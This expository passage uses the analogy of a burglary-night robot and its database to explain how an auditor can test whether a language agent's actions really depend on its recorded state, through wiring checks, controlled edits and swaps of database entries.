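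An auditor who wants to know whether a robot depends on its database can check the design first. Engineers could disconnect the camera from the controller, erase the controller's memory between decisions, and give it only the database entries. The auditor could then confirm from the wiring that current information reaches the controller only through the database. But the entries could still carry leaked information, and the controller's weights could still contain habits and general knowledge from training. A controller that had learned that the cleaner always locks up on Tuesdays might ignore the door's entry that day, even though the entry was its only current information about the door.

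The auditor can also edit an entry and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. If the auditor changes "back door: locked" to "back door: unlocked", the robot should go and lock the door. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models. The researchers changed the information that should decide an action and checked that the action changed as expected. They also changed irrelevant details and checked that the action stayed the same. Without the second check, a robot that reacts to any change in its database could pass.

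As with edits to a language model's weights, a successful edit shows that the robot used this entry for this decision, but not that the entry was its only source of information. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the robot may have looked at the door, seen that the bolt was in place and corrected the entry. Edits can also test only the entries that someone thinks to change.

Disconnecting the database, as in the test for a second copy of the key's location, checks for other sources more directly. But an empty database may confuse a robot that has never had one, so a fairer test replaces the entries with those from a randomly chosen night. Suppose the door is unlocked on half the nights, and the robot normally acts correctly on 95% of all nights. The swap would reduce this to 50% if the robot relied entirely on the database, and would leave it at 95% if the robot ignored the database.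 A result of 80% would suggest that the database decided the robot's action on about a third of nights, assuming that the robot's other information is as accurate as the database.

The ability that remains shows that the robot has knowledge outside the database, but not what that knowledge is or how often the robot uses it when the database is working. Similarly, Anthropic's removal of J-lens directions did not show what the language model was using for the tasks it could still do. A large drop in ability is not conclusive either, because the controller may have a good model of the house that it can't use while its database is wrong, much as LeWorldModel's planner could not use the position its own encoder had recorded. Retraining the controller to work without the database would show what it can learn, but not what it knew on the night of the burglary.
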